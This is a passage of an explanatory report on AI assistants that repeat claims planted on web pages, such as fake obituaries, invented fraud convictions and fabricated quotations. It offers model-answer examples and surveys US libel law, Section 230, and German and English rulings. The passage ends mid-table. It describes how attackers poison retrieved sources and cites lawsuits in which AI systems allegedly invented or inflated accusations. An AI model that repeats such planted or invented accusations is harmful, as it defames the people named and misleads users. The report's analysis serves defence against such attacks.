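These participants were looking for study material and had no reason to check the statement. Someone who asks directly whether Vorley has a conviction will pay more attention to the answer. The closer parallel is a user who asks for help with a complaint letter that mentions "Vorley's fraud conviction" in passing. If the assistant drafts the letter and adds near the end that the conviction "may be difficult to verify", the user could easily send it anyway. The correction should come first and state plainly what the assistant could not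 find.

In the same study, starting models' responses with "Wait a minute" to make them reconsider increased pushback, but it also made some models push back against true statements. Nearly every defence against planted claims has this trade-off.

### What developers' published rules require

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values. Two of them, honesty and care, bear directly on accusations, and the others are human agency, keeping harm to a minimum and being faithful to what people intend (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected". A person whom an answer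 accuses is surely affected, even though they aren't part of the conversation.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which preceded this update, gave "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of a mistake a model might make (OpenAI, 2025). Its suggested remedies included expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own decisions. The research on innuendo suggests that the second remedy would help the person concerned more, because it calls for showing the user the evidence.

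The same version gives no authority to instructions in search results and other tool outputs unless someone with authority has delegated it. That rule covers hidden commands but not planted claims, which needn't contain any instructions. Later changes address planted claims more directly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the October version adds a list of risks that includes manipulation by third parties. Planted claims are a clear example of such manipulation.

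The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution similarly asks Claude to match its confidence to the evidence, to treat instructions found in documents and search results as information, not commands, and to be sceptical of unreliable websites. It also says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic" and avoid deliberate vagueness, though it may openly decline to answer. Read strictly, this rules out writing "some sites say" when Claude has good reason to think the sites are worthless.

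Both companies leave the hardest choice, whether to tell the user about an accusation, to the model's judgment. Honesty may be a reason to mention it, and care for the person accused may be a reason to leave it out. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's five values often conflict and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A worked example with a stated threshold for repeating an unproven accusation against a private person would help.

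Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. On OpenAI's own measure of compliance with the Model Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. That score is an average over many kinds of request, so the score on questions about people could be much higher or lower.

### Three sample answers

The people, places and records in these answers are invented. The wording is based on the evidence above, but nobody has tested it on readers.

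The first user asks whether Corin Haldewick, a retired rowing coach, is dead. Two obituary sites say so.

> Corin Haldewick appears to be alive. His rowing club posted a video of him speaking at its dinner on December 3. Two websites say he died on November 28, but neither gives a place, a funeral home or a source. I found no announcement of his death from his family or the club.

The conclusion comes first because a worried user may read no further. It includes the word "appears" because it depends on the club having dated its video correctly, and one such word is enough. The video comes before the obituaries because it is the strongest evidence, and its date shows that it was recorded after the supposed death. The third sentence tells the user what a real notice would normally contain, so that they can judge the next notice they see themselves. The answer doesn't link to the obituary sites,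 which may exist only to attract visitors. It doesn't call the obituaries a hoax, since they could be about another man of the same name.

Without the video, the first sentence would have to change to "I can't tell whether Corin Haldewick has died," because two bad obituaries are poor evidence of his death but don't show that he is alive. The assistant should then suggest that a user who knows him call the club, since it can't make the call itself.

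The second user asks about Vorley's supposed conviction for insurance fraud.

> I found no reliable evidence that Tamsin Vorley has a fraud conviction. The claim comes from four complaint sites that use the same text and name no court, date or case number. The county court's online records show no criminal case against her since 2015. I couldn't search older cases or other courts.

This answer declines to judge the accusation and reports what the assistant's check found. "I found no reliable evidence" is weaker than "there is no evidence", which the assistant can't know, and stronger than "it is unclear", which would leave the accusation unresolved. The answer also expresses doubt in the first person, which worked better in the medical experiment. It says "fraud" because the user has already asked about it, but omits the sums and victims' names given on the complaint sites because they would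 make the story more vivid without making it better supported.

The second sentence describes the sources precisely rather than calling them "some sites". The last sentence states what the search didn't cover, which matters if Vorley once practised in another county. The answer avoids "fabricated" because identical text shows copying but doesn't prove the original was a lie. It also avoids words such as "controversy" and "concerns", which suggest there is something to be concerned about. If the user is choosing a dentist, the assistant could add that the professional regulator's register lists any restrictions on her licence.

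The third user asks whether Ilse Brandvold, a town councillor, insulted pensioners at a council meeting. A picture of the supposed quotation is circulating online.

> No. The council's full recording of the October 12 meeting shows that Ilse Brandvold didn't say this. She called the town's heating grant "badly designed" and asked for a new version. The earliest copy I found of the false quotation appeared two days later, in an image with no source.

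A flat "No" is justified because the recording covers the whole meeting at which she supposedly made the remark. Without a specific occasion to check, the assistant could say only that it had found no record of the remark. The answer puts her real words in quotation marks and omits the false ones, so a reader who copies part of it, or another model that retrieves it, can't pick up the invented sentence with her name attached. From the real remark, the user can also see what the image may have distorted and replace the false version with what she said. The assistant should link to the recording, ideally at the right minute.

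All three answers are four or five sentences long. More detail would give the user more to check, but it would also make the correction easier to miss.

### "But ten sites say so"

A user who gets the second answer may well object that ten sites report the conviction. The assistant shouldn't give way simply because the user has repeated the claim, and it shouldn't just repeat its own answer either. The objection is reasonable on its face, so it deserves an explanation:

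> Those ten pages use the same text, so I'm counting them as one source. None of them explains how its author knows this. A case number, or a report by a journalist who was in court, would change my answer.

In this reply, the assistant describes what is wrong with these pages without lecturing the user about misinformation. It also says what would change its mind, so a user with real evidence can present it. The assistant must have looked at all ten pages before saying this. If it has seen only four, it should ask for the others or search again, because one of the other six could be a local newspaper's courtroom report.

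Long conversations make it harder for an assistant to abstain. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of up to nine turns and found that it abstained less reliably on the last question when the earlier questions had been answerable. If a user asks where Vorley trained, where she works and when she opened her practice, and gets a correct answer each time, the model may then be more likely to answer a question about the conviction. The test used one small, older model, but a developer could easily repeat it on a current one with questions about people.

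### When to leave an accusation out

Many users who are shown an accusation against someone asked only for a short biography, a phone number or a list of nearby dentists. The case for leaving the accusation out is strongest here, because the assistant would be introducing it to someone who may never have heard it, and neither a hedge nor a correction would fully repair the damage. Cattan and colleagues advise handling misinformation by disregarding the false source and answering from reliable ones, which fits this situation well.

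A sensible rule would be to volunteer an accusation only if it is well supported and relevant to the question. The four complaint posts about Vorley are not well supported, so an assistant should leave them out unless the question is about them. If Vorley had a 30-year-old conviction for shoplifting, it might be well supported but irrelevant to a user asking about her research on gum disease. A recent ruling that she had billed patients for treatment they never received would meet both conditions if the user were choosing a dentist, and leaving it out would be a serious failure.

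The hardest cases combine high stakes with weak evidence. Suppose a parent asks an assistant what is known about a childminder, and one anonymous post accuses the childminder of hurting a child. Repeating the post could ruin an innocent person, but ignoring it could put a child at risk. The assistant can avoid both by directing the parent to checks that don't depend on the post, such as the official register, inspection reports and references from other families. It should give the same advice about every childminder, because if it recommended checks only for those accused online, users would soon learn to treat the recommendation as a sign of an accusation.

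Public figures need a partial exception to leaving false claims out. When a false claim has itself become news, a biography without it is incomplete, and the user may be trying to find out about it. The assistant can then describe the episode as a hoax and say who established that. For a private person, there is rarely any such coverage to cite, and adding "false rumours of fraud" to a biography unprompted would give the rumours a wider audience than the complaint sites did.

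## When is a company liable in the United States for repeating a planted claim?

The main American lawsuits over AI answers concern accusations that a system allegedly invented, exaggerated or attached to the wrong person. None of them is about a planted claim, so the answer depends on general libel law. A company is most likely to be liable when its assistant accuses a private person of a crime in the assistant's own words, and keeps doing so after someone has shown the company that the accusation is false. Even then, a federal statute, Section 230, may protect the company.

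### What the person named has to prove

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, and libel is its written form. The rules vary by state, but the plaintiff generally has to prove that the statement was false, reached somebody else and caused harm, and that the publisher was at fault.

The previous section's accusation against an invented dentist, "Vorley has a conviction for insurance fraud", is a statement of fact because court files can prove it wrong. AI companies argue that reasonable readers don't take their products' answers as fact because the products warn of mistakes. Law professor Eugene Volokh rejects this argument in *Large Libel Models*, a post on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. A disclaimer can't waive Vorley's rights because she never accepted the company's terms, even if users did, but it can still affect how readers understand an answer.

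Publication requires only one reader besides the person named. If Vorley were the only person who ever asked about her conviction, she would have no claim. It can be hard to prove that someone else read the answer because conversations with an assistant are private. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 answers from August to October 2025, several of which contained accusations of sexual assault or claims that he had a criminal record. Google doesn't contend that they were true. Reuters reported that Google told the court Starbuck had misused its tools to produce the statements and hadn't named anyone who was misled (Brittain, 2025).

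In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Starbuck alleged that Google's own AI admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could hardly rely on a system he accused of constant falsehood. Judge Meghan Adams (2026) let the case proceed anyway, because at this stage a Delaware court considers only whether an allegation could possibly be true. To win, Starbuck will need better evidence, such as Google's logs or testimony from people who saw the answers.

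The fault requirement depends on who is suing. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. Strict liability is theoretically possible for purely private matters, but almost every state requires negligence there too, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*.

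Many states presume harm when a statement accuses someone of a serious crime, a rule known as defamation per se. The Supreme Court limited this rule in Gertz v. Robert Welch (1974), so a private plaintiff who proves only negligence on a matter of public concern must also prove actual harm. Lost business counts as actual harm, and distress may too. Adams found that Starbuck's alleged fear of attack was enough at this stage, even though Tennessee law doesn't presume damages.

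### Why "some sites say" is not a defence

Under the republication rule, whoever repeats a defamatory statement is liable as if they had made it. Without the rule, anyone could avoid liability for spreading a lie by crediting it to someone else. "Some sites say Vorley has a fraud conviction" is literally true, but a court would ask whether she has the conviction. Adding "allegedly" or naming the source doesn't change that.

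Linking to the source doesn't excuse a company whose assistant repeats a defamatory claim. American courts generally hold that merely linking to a defamatory page doesn't republish it, but an assistant that states the accusation and then links to the page has repeated it. A link helps mainly when it shows the reader the facts behind an opinion offered in the answer.

Courts read a statement in context. An answer that mentions the accusation only to explain that no court record supports it doesn't tell the reader that Vorley is guilty, so the wording recommended in the previous section is much safer than a bare "allegedly".

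The rule is less strict for businesses that only pass material along. A bookshop is liable for a libellous book only if it knows or has reason to know what the book contains. An AI company might claim the same treatment, since none of its employees wrote the answer. Volokh argues that the company should be at least as liable as a bookshop, because it built the program that produced the words and can take steps to prevent a repeat.

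### Invented claims and planted claims

The distinction between invented and planted claims appears throughout the case law, although judges haven't yet had to rule on it. Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?*, about a Utah man's suit over sex crime allegations in Google's AI Overviews, observes that such plaintiffs usually allege that the accusation appears only in the AI's answer, rather than that the AI repeated a bad source ("Garbage In, Garbage Out"). A planted accusation is on someone else's page, and the assistant may have summarised it perfectly.

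| Case | What went wrong, according to the plaintiff | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walters v. OpenAI | ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | An AI Overview named the company in a lawsuit against others | Allegations unproven as of mid-2026 |
| Keene v. Google | AI Overviews gave him another man's life sentence, among other errors | Partly survived dismissal in September 2026, amended October 14 |
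| Starbuck v. Google | Google's AI invented accusations and sources | Motion to dismiss denied July 24, 2026 |
| Grybniak v. Google and v. X | AI answers turned unproven fraud charges into a court finding | Two suits, reported in June 2026 |

Walters is the only one of these cases that reached a judgment on the evidence. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023 after ChatGPT told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzling from a gun rights group. *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (Brown and Hummel, 2024) reports that the judge refused to dismiss the suit in January 2024. After discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, she ruled for OpenAI.

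The facts of Walters v. OpenAI were unusually favourable to the company. The law firm Quinn Emanuel lists four that the court stressed: ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it couldn't open the document he asked about, OpenAI's terms warned of errors, he had his own copy of the document, and he quickly recognised the answer as false. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, he confirmed the error within 90 minutes. Walters also presented no evidence of negligence, and the court treated him as a public figure who hadn't shown actual malice. A patient who reads that her dentist is a fraudster has no court file to check, so the case offers companies limited reassurance about ordinary searches.

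Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, and four of its officers sued Google in March 2025, according to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*. An AI Overview had allegedly said that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general was actually suing other companies. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* reports that Google cited four sources, none of which supported the accusation, and that one customer cancelled a $150,000 project after seeing the accusation. Wolf River is seeking between $110 million and $210 million.

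The case of James Keene, whose work for the FBI inspired the television series "Black Bird", is closer to one involving a planted claim. Keene alleges that Google's AI Overviews said he was serving a life sentence, "according to Wikipedia". He says the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. The description seems to match the convicted man he befriended in prison for the FBI. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the judge treated Keene as a limited public figure, who must prove actual malice, and left open whether Google had displayed a disclaimer. The amended complaint adds AI Overviews answers from as late as September 28, 2026. None of these allegations has been proven.

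If a vandal had put the life sentence into Wikipedia, as someone once did with the assassination story about John Seigenthaler, Google could argue that it had summarized the article accurately. Keene could no longer win by showing that the answer differed from its source. He would have to show that Google should have known not to trust the article, and Google would have a much stronger claim to Section 230 protection.

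Sergii Grybniak's suits fall between cases where an AI invents a claim and cases where it repeats one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused him of fraud in a sale of crypto tokens. A federal court found that he had sold unregistered securities but left the fraud allegations for trial, and he then settled without admitting or denying them. Grok allegedly answered that he had committed securities fraud according to the SEC "and a federal court ruling". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), which counts these as the eighth and ninth American libel claims over AI output, notes that the statement seems right about the SEC and wrong about the court. Newspapers are often sued over this kind of overstatement, so judges have more precedent for it than for pure hallucination.

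### Fault when the falsehood is on someone else's page

An accusation that an AI assistant invented is easy to trace to the company's product. If the accusation was planted, the company can point to the page and argue that an attacker deceived it, as DuckDuckGo did when it said Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". That explanation doesn't necessarily defeat a negligence claim, because someone who can foresee a deception may have to take reasonable precautions against it. After the publicity about planted pages in 2026, an AI company can hardly argue that it couldn't foresee them.

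It is harder to say what counts as reasonable. A private plaintiff could argue that the assistant should have treated four identical complaint posts as one source, or looked for a court record before calling anyone a criminal. The SearchGEO results would help this argument, because planted pages misled some models but not others. The company could answer that the most resistant model also rejected a genuine product, and that a shopping test shows little about how models handle claims about fraud convictions. Volokh (2023) acknowledges in *Large Libel Models?* that judges and juries would have to evaluate such complicated technical claims.

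A public figure will usually be unable to prove that the company was at fault before it was notified of the false claim. The company must have known that the particular statement was probably false. Knowing that its product sometimes makes mistakes isn't enough, and Walters lost on that point. The Supreme Court suggested in St. Amant v. Thompson (1968) that a publisher may be reckless if it relies wholly on an unverified anonymous telephone call, and an anonymous complaint post is a close modern equivalent. But that case was about a person who had reason to doubt the claim, and at an AI company usually nobody sees the post or the answer.

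Adams applied the established rule that a plaintiff must show actual malice by the people in an organisation who are responsible for the publication. Suppose a model's logged reasoning describes the complaint sites as suspicious, but its answer repeats their accusation. The log probably wouldn't prove actual malice unless an employee had read it. It could still be strong evidence of negligence, because the company hadn't designed the product to act on its own warning.

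### The reporting privileges

Journalists can repeat some accusations without vouching for them. AI companies will probably claim the same privileges, but these mostly don't fit planted claims.

The fair report privilege covers fair and accurate accounts of official proceedings and documents. It could protect an assistant's report that prosecutors had charged Vorley, even if she turned out to be innocent. It wouldn't cover repeating claims from a complaint site or a forged indictment, because neither is an official source. The account must be accurate, so if Grybniak's version of events is right, an answer that turned an SEC allegation into a court finding would fall outside the privilege.

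The fair report privilege may protect a company that repeats a claim planted in a lawsuit. Anyone who can pay a filing fee can make false accusations in a complaint. In some states, the privilege covers an accurate summary of the complaint as soon as the complaint is filed, while others have been reluctant to extend it until a judge has acted. An assistant should therefore state who made the allegation and that no court has ruled on it.

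Some courts recognise a neutral reportage privilege for reporting serious charges that a responsible, prominent organisation makes against a public figure. The privilege comes from Edwards v. National Audubon Society (1977), and many states have rejected it or never adopted it. It wouldn't cover four anonymous posts about a dentist. A third protection, the wire service defence, helps outlets that reprint a story from a reputable news agency without reason to doubt it. A company could make a good argument by analogy if its assistant relied on the Associated Press, but not if it relied on WKNA49, the fake local broadcaster in the rabies story.

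Texas goes further and protects accurate reports of third-party allegations on matters of public concern. Its statute lists newspapers, periodicals and broadcasters, so an AI company would first have to persuade a court that the statute also applies to it.

### Section 230 and the question of whose words they are

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so the dispute is over whether the AI company helped create the defamatory part of the answer.

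The leading case, Zeran v. America Online (1997), involved a planted claim. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts with offensive slogans about the attack and told buyers to phone Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats, and more posts appeared after he complained to AOL. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even though Zeran had told the company about the hoax.

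Later courts gave search engines the same protection. In O'Kroley v. Fastcase (2016), a Google snippet ran together the entries for two lawsuits and seemed to link Colin O'Kroley to an indecency case involving a child. The court ruled for Google because Google had only reproduced text from another website. Courts have also protected individuals who copy other people's online posts. Section 230 therefore overrides much of the republication rule online.

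Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT* that an AI company loses Section 230 immunity when its program makes an accusation that isn't in the source text. Courts ask whether a defendant "materially contributed" to what makes the content unlawful, and a company that supplies the whole accusation clearly has. It doesn't matter that the model learned every word from other people, since human writers did too. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by Chatbot* similarly argues that a company can't claim to have "remixed" existing material if the falsehood didn't exist before the chatbot published it.

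Neither argument settles the matter for planted claims, because the falsehood existed before the model repeated it. Volokh concedes in a footnote that a program "may still be immune" if it accurately restates or summarises existing material, even in different words. He was writing about training data, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a retrieved page. Liability probably depends on what the model added to the planted claim.

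| What the page contains | What the assistant writes | Who supplied the defamatory part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Vorley has a fraud conviction" | The same sentence, quoted with a link | The page |
| "Vorley has a fraud conviction" | The same claim in new words | Mainly the page, but this is disputed |
| "I think Vorley cheated me" | "Vorley has a fraud conviction" | The model |
| Four copies of one post | "Several independent sources confirm the conviction" | The page supplied the accusation, and the model the false confirmation |
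| An obvious joke | The joke as a plain statement of fact | Arguably the model, because it removed the signs of a joke |

The last two situations are common with planted claims. An assistant that describes a synthetic consensus as independent confirmation adds a falsehood that makes the accusation more believable. The author of a satirical page may not be liable, because no reasonable reader would take the page literally. The statement becomes defamatory only when the assistant repeats it without the satirical context.

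The second row is the hardest case. The assistant states the accusation in its own voice. Volokh points out that readers then associate it with the AI product's credibility, whereas they can still recognise a blog post in search results as the blogger's. That argument applies fully to planted claims. His other policy argument, that immunity would leave the victim with nobody to sue, is weaker because whoever wrote the planted page is liable. That person may be anonymous, abroad or penniless, but the same was true of whoever framed Zeran.

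Supporters of immunity also make a practical argument that an AI answer can be a valuable first attempt at research, which the user then checks. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* describes this as perhaps their strongest argument. But when a claim has been planted, checking it may lead the user back to the attacker's pages. The argument is stronger when the answer separates what a source says from what the assistant could confirm.

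Recent rulings on algorithms give plaintiffs some support. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous video was the company's own speech and so was not protected by Section 230. A court that accepted that reasoning would probably reach the same result for an AI assistant's written answer. In May 2026, a Munich court also treated an AI Overview as Google's own content, though under German law.

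According to TechHelp, no American court has decided whether Section 230 protects a search company whose own system generates a defamatory statement. Yet the description of the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion between Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer, says that the statute offers no protection for AI-generated content. That may well be right for invented accusations, but it is too broad for accurate summaries. In its motion in the Starbuck case, Google argued only about publication, actual malice and damages. It assumed, for that motion only, that an AI answer can be defamatory, and Adams expressly took no position on the point.

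Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, argue that immunity depends on technical design, and distinguish systems that quote from systems that write new text. They warn courts to consider which designs their rulings will encourage. This matters for planted claims because, if quoting is immune and summarising isn't, a company may face the least legal risk by reproducing the attacker's page word for word without evaluating it.

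### What changes after a notice

If Section 230 applies, a victim's notice to the company makes little legal difference. AOL and Google both kept their immunity after victims had complained. If Section 230 doesn't apply, the notice may be the most important document in the case, because the company can no longer say it didn't know the claim was planted.

Volokh compares the company to a newspaper. In Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a libel verdict against a newspaper that had deliberately avoided the truth, partly because nobody there listened to tapes that could have cleared the plaintiff. An AI company takes a similar risk if it ignores solid evidence, sent to it directly, that a claim is false. Volokh suggests a filter that checks finished answers against a list of statements the company knows to be false. It would miss some variations and block some legitimate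 answers, but he thinks the law should require only reasonable steps.

For a planted claim, the company could also stop its search tool from retrieving the page. That is simpler than filtering every possible wording, though the company would have to block copies on other sites too. A permanent block on any answer connecting Vorley with fraud would be a mistake, since a court might convict her next year. The company would have to recheck the claim when new evidence appeared.

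A denial alone doesn't establish actual malice, since guilty people deny accusations too. Volokh doubts that a company should have to investigate when its program accurately relays an allegation from a credible source and the subject disputes it. If Elizabeth Holmes had demanded in 2015 that an AI company stop its assistant from repeating the Wall Street Journal's reporting on Theranos, the AI company would have been right to refuse, and could have done so safely because truth is a complete defence. Planted claims differ because the source isn't credible. A useful notice from Vorley would therefore include the question, the dated answer, the complaint pages and a letter from the court clerk confirming that there was no conviction.

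Notice is central to both recent rulings against Google. Starbuck posted about false answers on X in December 2023 and February 2024, tagging Google and several senior employees, and wrote to its legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. All 22 answers in the suit came after those letters. Keene says he complained to Google repeatedly in 2025 and that Google apologized privately, blaming an unknown error by its AI platform. His amended complaint alleges that false statements continued for seventeen months.

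These facts help both plaintiffs but don't yet prove actual malice. Adams hadn't seen the letters and didn't know which statements they identified. She held only that the letters might have described the same falsehoods and reached the people who could have stopped them. Starbuck will have to prove that they did by clear and convincing evidence. Walters also survived a motion to dismiss before losing on the evidence, so the July ruling is a poor guide to who will win.

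Some proposals would make notice part of the immunity test. The James Madison Institute (2025), a Florida think tank, suggests treating an AI system as a content provider only under several conditions, including actual harm and unreasonable inaction after notice. But its conditions refer to "hallucination", so the victim of a planted claim might never meet them, even after sending perfect evidence.

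### Deaths, crimes and quotations

A false report of death is usually not defamatory. In Cohen v. New York Times (1912), a New York court held that a false notice of a man's death was not libellous, because dying doesn't disgrace anyone. New Jersey's supreme court reached a similar result in Decker v. Princeton Packet (1989), after a newspaper printed a false obituary without verifying it. Corin Haldewick, the invented rowing coach whom two websites declared dead, would therefore be unlikely to win a libel suit over that statement.

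Added details can change this, because a report that he died of an overdose or while robbing a shop also accuses him of something. If the false report cost him money, perhaps because his club cancelled a contract, he might sue for injurious falsehood. He would then typically have to prove the financial loss and that the company knew the report was false or was reckless about whether it was true. American libel law therefore gives companies little reason to prevent false reports of death, which are among the most common planted claims.

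Accusations of crime are the classic case of defamation. Small errors don't make a statement false in law, but misstating the stage of a criminal case can, because it changes the substance. If prosecutors charged Vorley with fraud and a jury acquitted her, a company could defend saying that she was charged, but not that she was convicted. Private people have the strongest claims, since they usually need to prove only negligence.

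Masson v. New Yorker Magazine (1991) is the main authority on quotations. Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, sued over a profile in which the journalist Janet Malcolm quoted him as calling himself an "intellectual gigolo". He said he had never used the phrase. The Supreme Court held that deliberately changing a speaker's words doesn't amount to knowing falsity unless it materially changes their meaning. It also recognised that a false quotation can harm someone by attributing a damaging fact to them, or by making them look like someone who would say it. A jury eventually found for Malcolm.

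Under this test, ChatGPT's "stupid trade war" is probably harmless, because Justin Trudeau had said something close to it. The invented insult to pensioners is different, because councillor Ilse Brandvold said nothing like it and voters might think less of her for it. But Masson was about a writer who had allegedly altered the words herself. An assistant that copies a planted quotation exactly hasn't altered anything, so Brandvold, as a public official, would have to prove that the company knew or strongly suspected the quotation was fake.

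The precautions that lawyers have proposed for hallucinated quotations wouldn't help her. *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, suggests that a company might be negligent if it doesn't check that quotations exist in the training data. A planted quotation would pass an equivalent check of the web, because the attacker has put it there. To catch it, a company would have to compare it with the recording of the meeting, and no American court has yet said whether reasonable care requires that.

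## How do courts and data-protection rules elsewhere treat the same answer?

German courts have twice ordered Google to stop repeating false AI answers. None of the American lawsuits described above has yet led to such an order. In both German cases the AI had confused the claimant with somebody else, so neither ruling is about a planted claim. People in the European Union can also use data-protection law, which covers false statements whether or not they damage anyone's reputation.

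### The Munich case

Verlagshaus24 is the online shop of a Munich publisher with 12 brands. When someone typed its name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". On January 20, 2026, that search produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the alleged scam, such as subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers on what to do. A search six days later gave a similar answer.

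The AI had apparently confused the publisher with other companies. According to the judgment by Munich Regional Court I (2026), both answers cited a law firm's warning that mentioned neither of the two claimants, the publisher and its subsidiary. Their lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in, but on February 10 the search still returned much the same accusations. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information.

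On May 28 the court granted most of the injunction they wanted. German law distinguishes between making a statement and helping people find someone else's. Under rulings by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, a search engine that lists links does the second, and has to act only once someone has pointed out an obvious violation. Google wanted the same treatment for AI Overviews. The Munich court refused, for several reasons:

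- The overview had its own wording and structure, from the opening "Yes" to the closing advice.
- It made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.
- Only Google controls the AI and its algorithms.
- People can use the web without AI Overviews, whereas they could hardly use it without search engines.
- Google can compare an answer with the pages behind it, even if it can't investigate those pages.
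- The victims had nobody else to sue over the invented claims, because the linked pages had never made them.

Google also argued that users know AI makes mistakes and can follow the links. The court replied that a statement doesn't become lawful because readers could disprove it with more research. German press law already protects people against false headlines because some readers see only the front page, and the court applied the same reasoning here. It added that AI Overviews would lose much of their usefulness if users had to check every link. But it stressed that nothing in the answer suggested it might be unreliable, so a specific statement of doubt inside the answer might count for more than a general label.

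The court left open whether Google is liable before anyone complains, because these claimants had complained twice. It said that after a complaint, Google must check for more than obvious violations.

The court can fine Google up to €250,000 for each breach of the injunction, or hold its managers in custody for up to six months. By the time of the hearing, Google's overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because the algorithm might produce the old text again and Google hadn't signed an undertaking backed by a penalty. It also declined to limit the injunction to Germany.

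The claimants lost on two statements. The first was that they worked with a debt collection agency, which the court didn't consider damaging enough to make Google prove it. The second was that they sold subscriptions and collected payments in a disreputable way, which the court said the overview had never stated. But the screenshot in the official German text, LG München I (2026), seems to end with almost those words, although they describe a "known scheme" without naming the publisher.

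The ruling isn't final. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and that it planned to appeal.

### Does the reasoning reach a person, or a faithful summary?

The Munich claimants were companies, but a second court soon applied the reasoning to a person. In August 2026 a colleague told a German doctor that, according to Google's AI Mode, his hospital had suspended him and a court had convicted him of a crime. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that these events concerned another former university professor. The doctor complained to Google the same day, but Google refused to act, even after a lawyer's letter. On September 24, less than four weeks after the doctor had learned of the statements, the Aachen Regional Court prohibited them. His sworn statement was enough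 to make their falsity credible, though the judges also knew that the criminal case had been against someone else.

The Aachen court remarked that Google could easily have checked the statements, because its own AI would have found them false if given the doctor's objections. This would be unreliable as a general method, since a model may agree with an objection simply because someone has made it. A guilty person could then clear their name by complaining. Comparing the answer with its sources is safer, and it would have worked here, since the linked newspaper articles didn't name the doctor, according to Schebitz (2026), in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*.

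That comparison would not detect a planted claim. Suppose an AI Overview states, in its own words, that the invented dentist Tamsin Vorley has a fraud conviction, and the same claim appears on four complaint sites. Several of the Munich court's reasons would then no longer apply, because the claim is in the sources and Vorley could in theory sue whoever wrote it.

A less noticed part of the judgment suggests that Google could be liable anyway. Google argued that some of the statements, such as that the publisher ignored written enquiries, came from customer reviews. The court held that Google had made the claims its own by rewording them and, because they were damaging, had to prove them true. Reviews by unknown users did not prove them, and Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked the reviews. On this reasoning, if Google paraphrases four anonymous complaint posts, the paraphrase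 is its own statement and the posts are no defence.

A Berlin court's decision four days later points the other way. A perfume company objected to AI texts that named its products and recommended cheaper "scent twins". SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) reports that the texts largely stayed within the ordinary search results and linked each statement to one of them. The court concluded that users would see the texts as a search format, and rejected the claim. But it was deciding whether Google had used the trademarks in its own advertising, not who had accused someone of fraud.

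Lawyers disagree about which approach should prevail. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) considers the Berlin court's approach closer to the traditional European distinction between content providers and intermediaries, and warns that the Munich court's could make companies remove too much. The Munich ruling's passage on reviews is the closer precedent for an accusation against a person, but a higher court could still limit the ruling to claims that no source supports. An answer that quoted a complaint site word for word and linked to it would be even harder to attribute to Google, much as it would be under Section 230 in the United States.

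Truth remains a defence. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* and the site's earlier coverage describe a September 2025 case in which the Frankfurt Regional Court dismissed a claim about an AI Overview on medical procedures. The court accepted that a false Overview could be unlawful, but found that this one wasn't false when read as a whole.

### What different wordings mean in English law

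English libel law gives more precise guidance on wording. A court first decides what the words would mean to an ordinary reasonable reader, and the publisher must then prove that meaning true. In Chase v News Group Newspapers (2002), a nurse sued the Sun over a report that police were investigating her in connection with the deaths of children. The Court of Appeal described three levels of meaning that such a report can have:

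1. The person is guilty.
2. There are reasonable grounds to suspect the person.
3. There are grounds to investigate whether the person is responsible.

The levels are a guide, and context can move a sentence from one to another. Applied to Vorley, they would probably work like this:

| Wording of the answer | Likely level | What the company would have to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Vorley committed insurance fraud" | 1 | She committed it |
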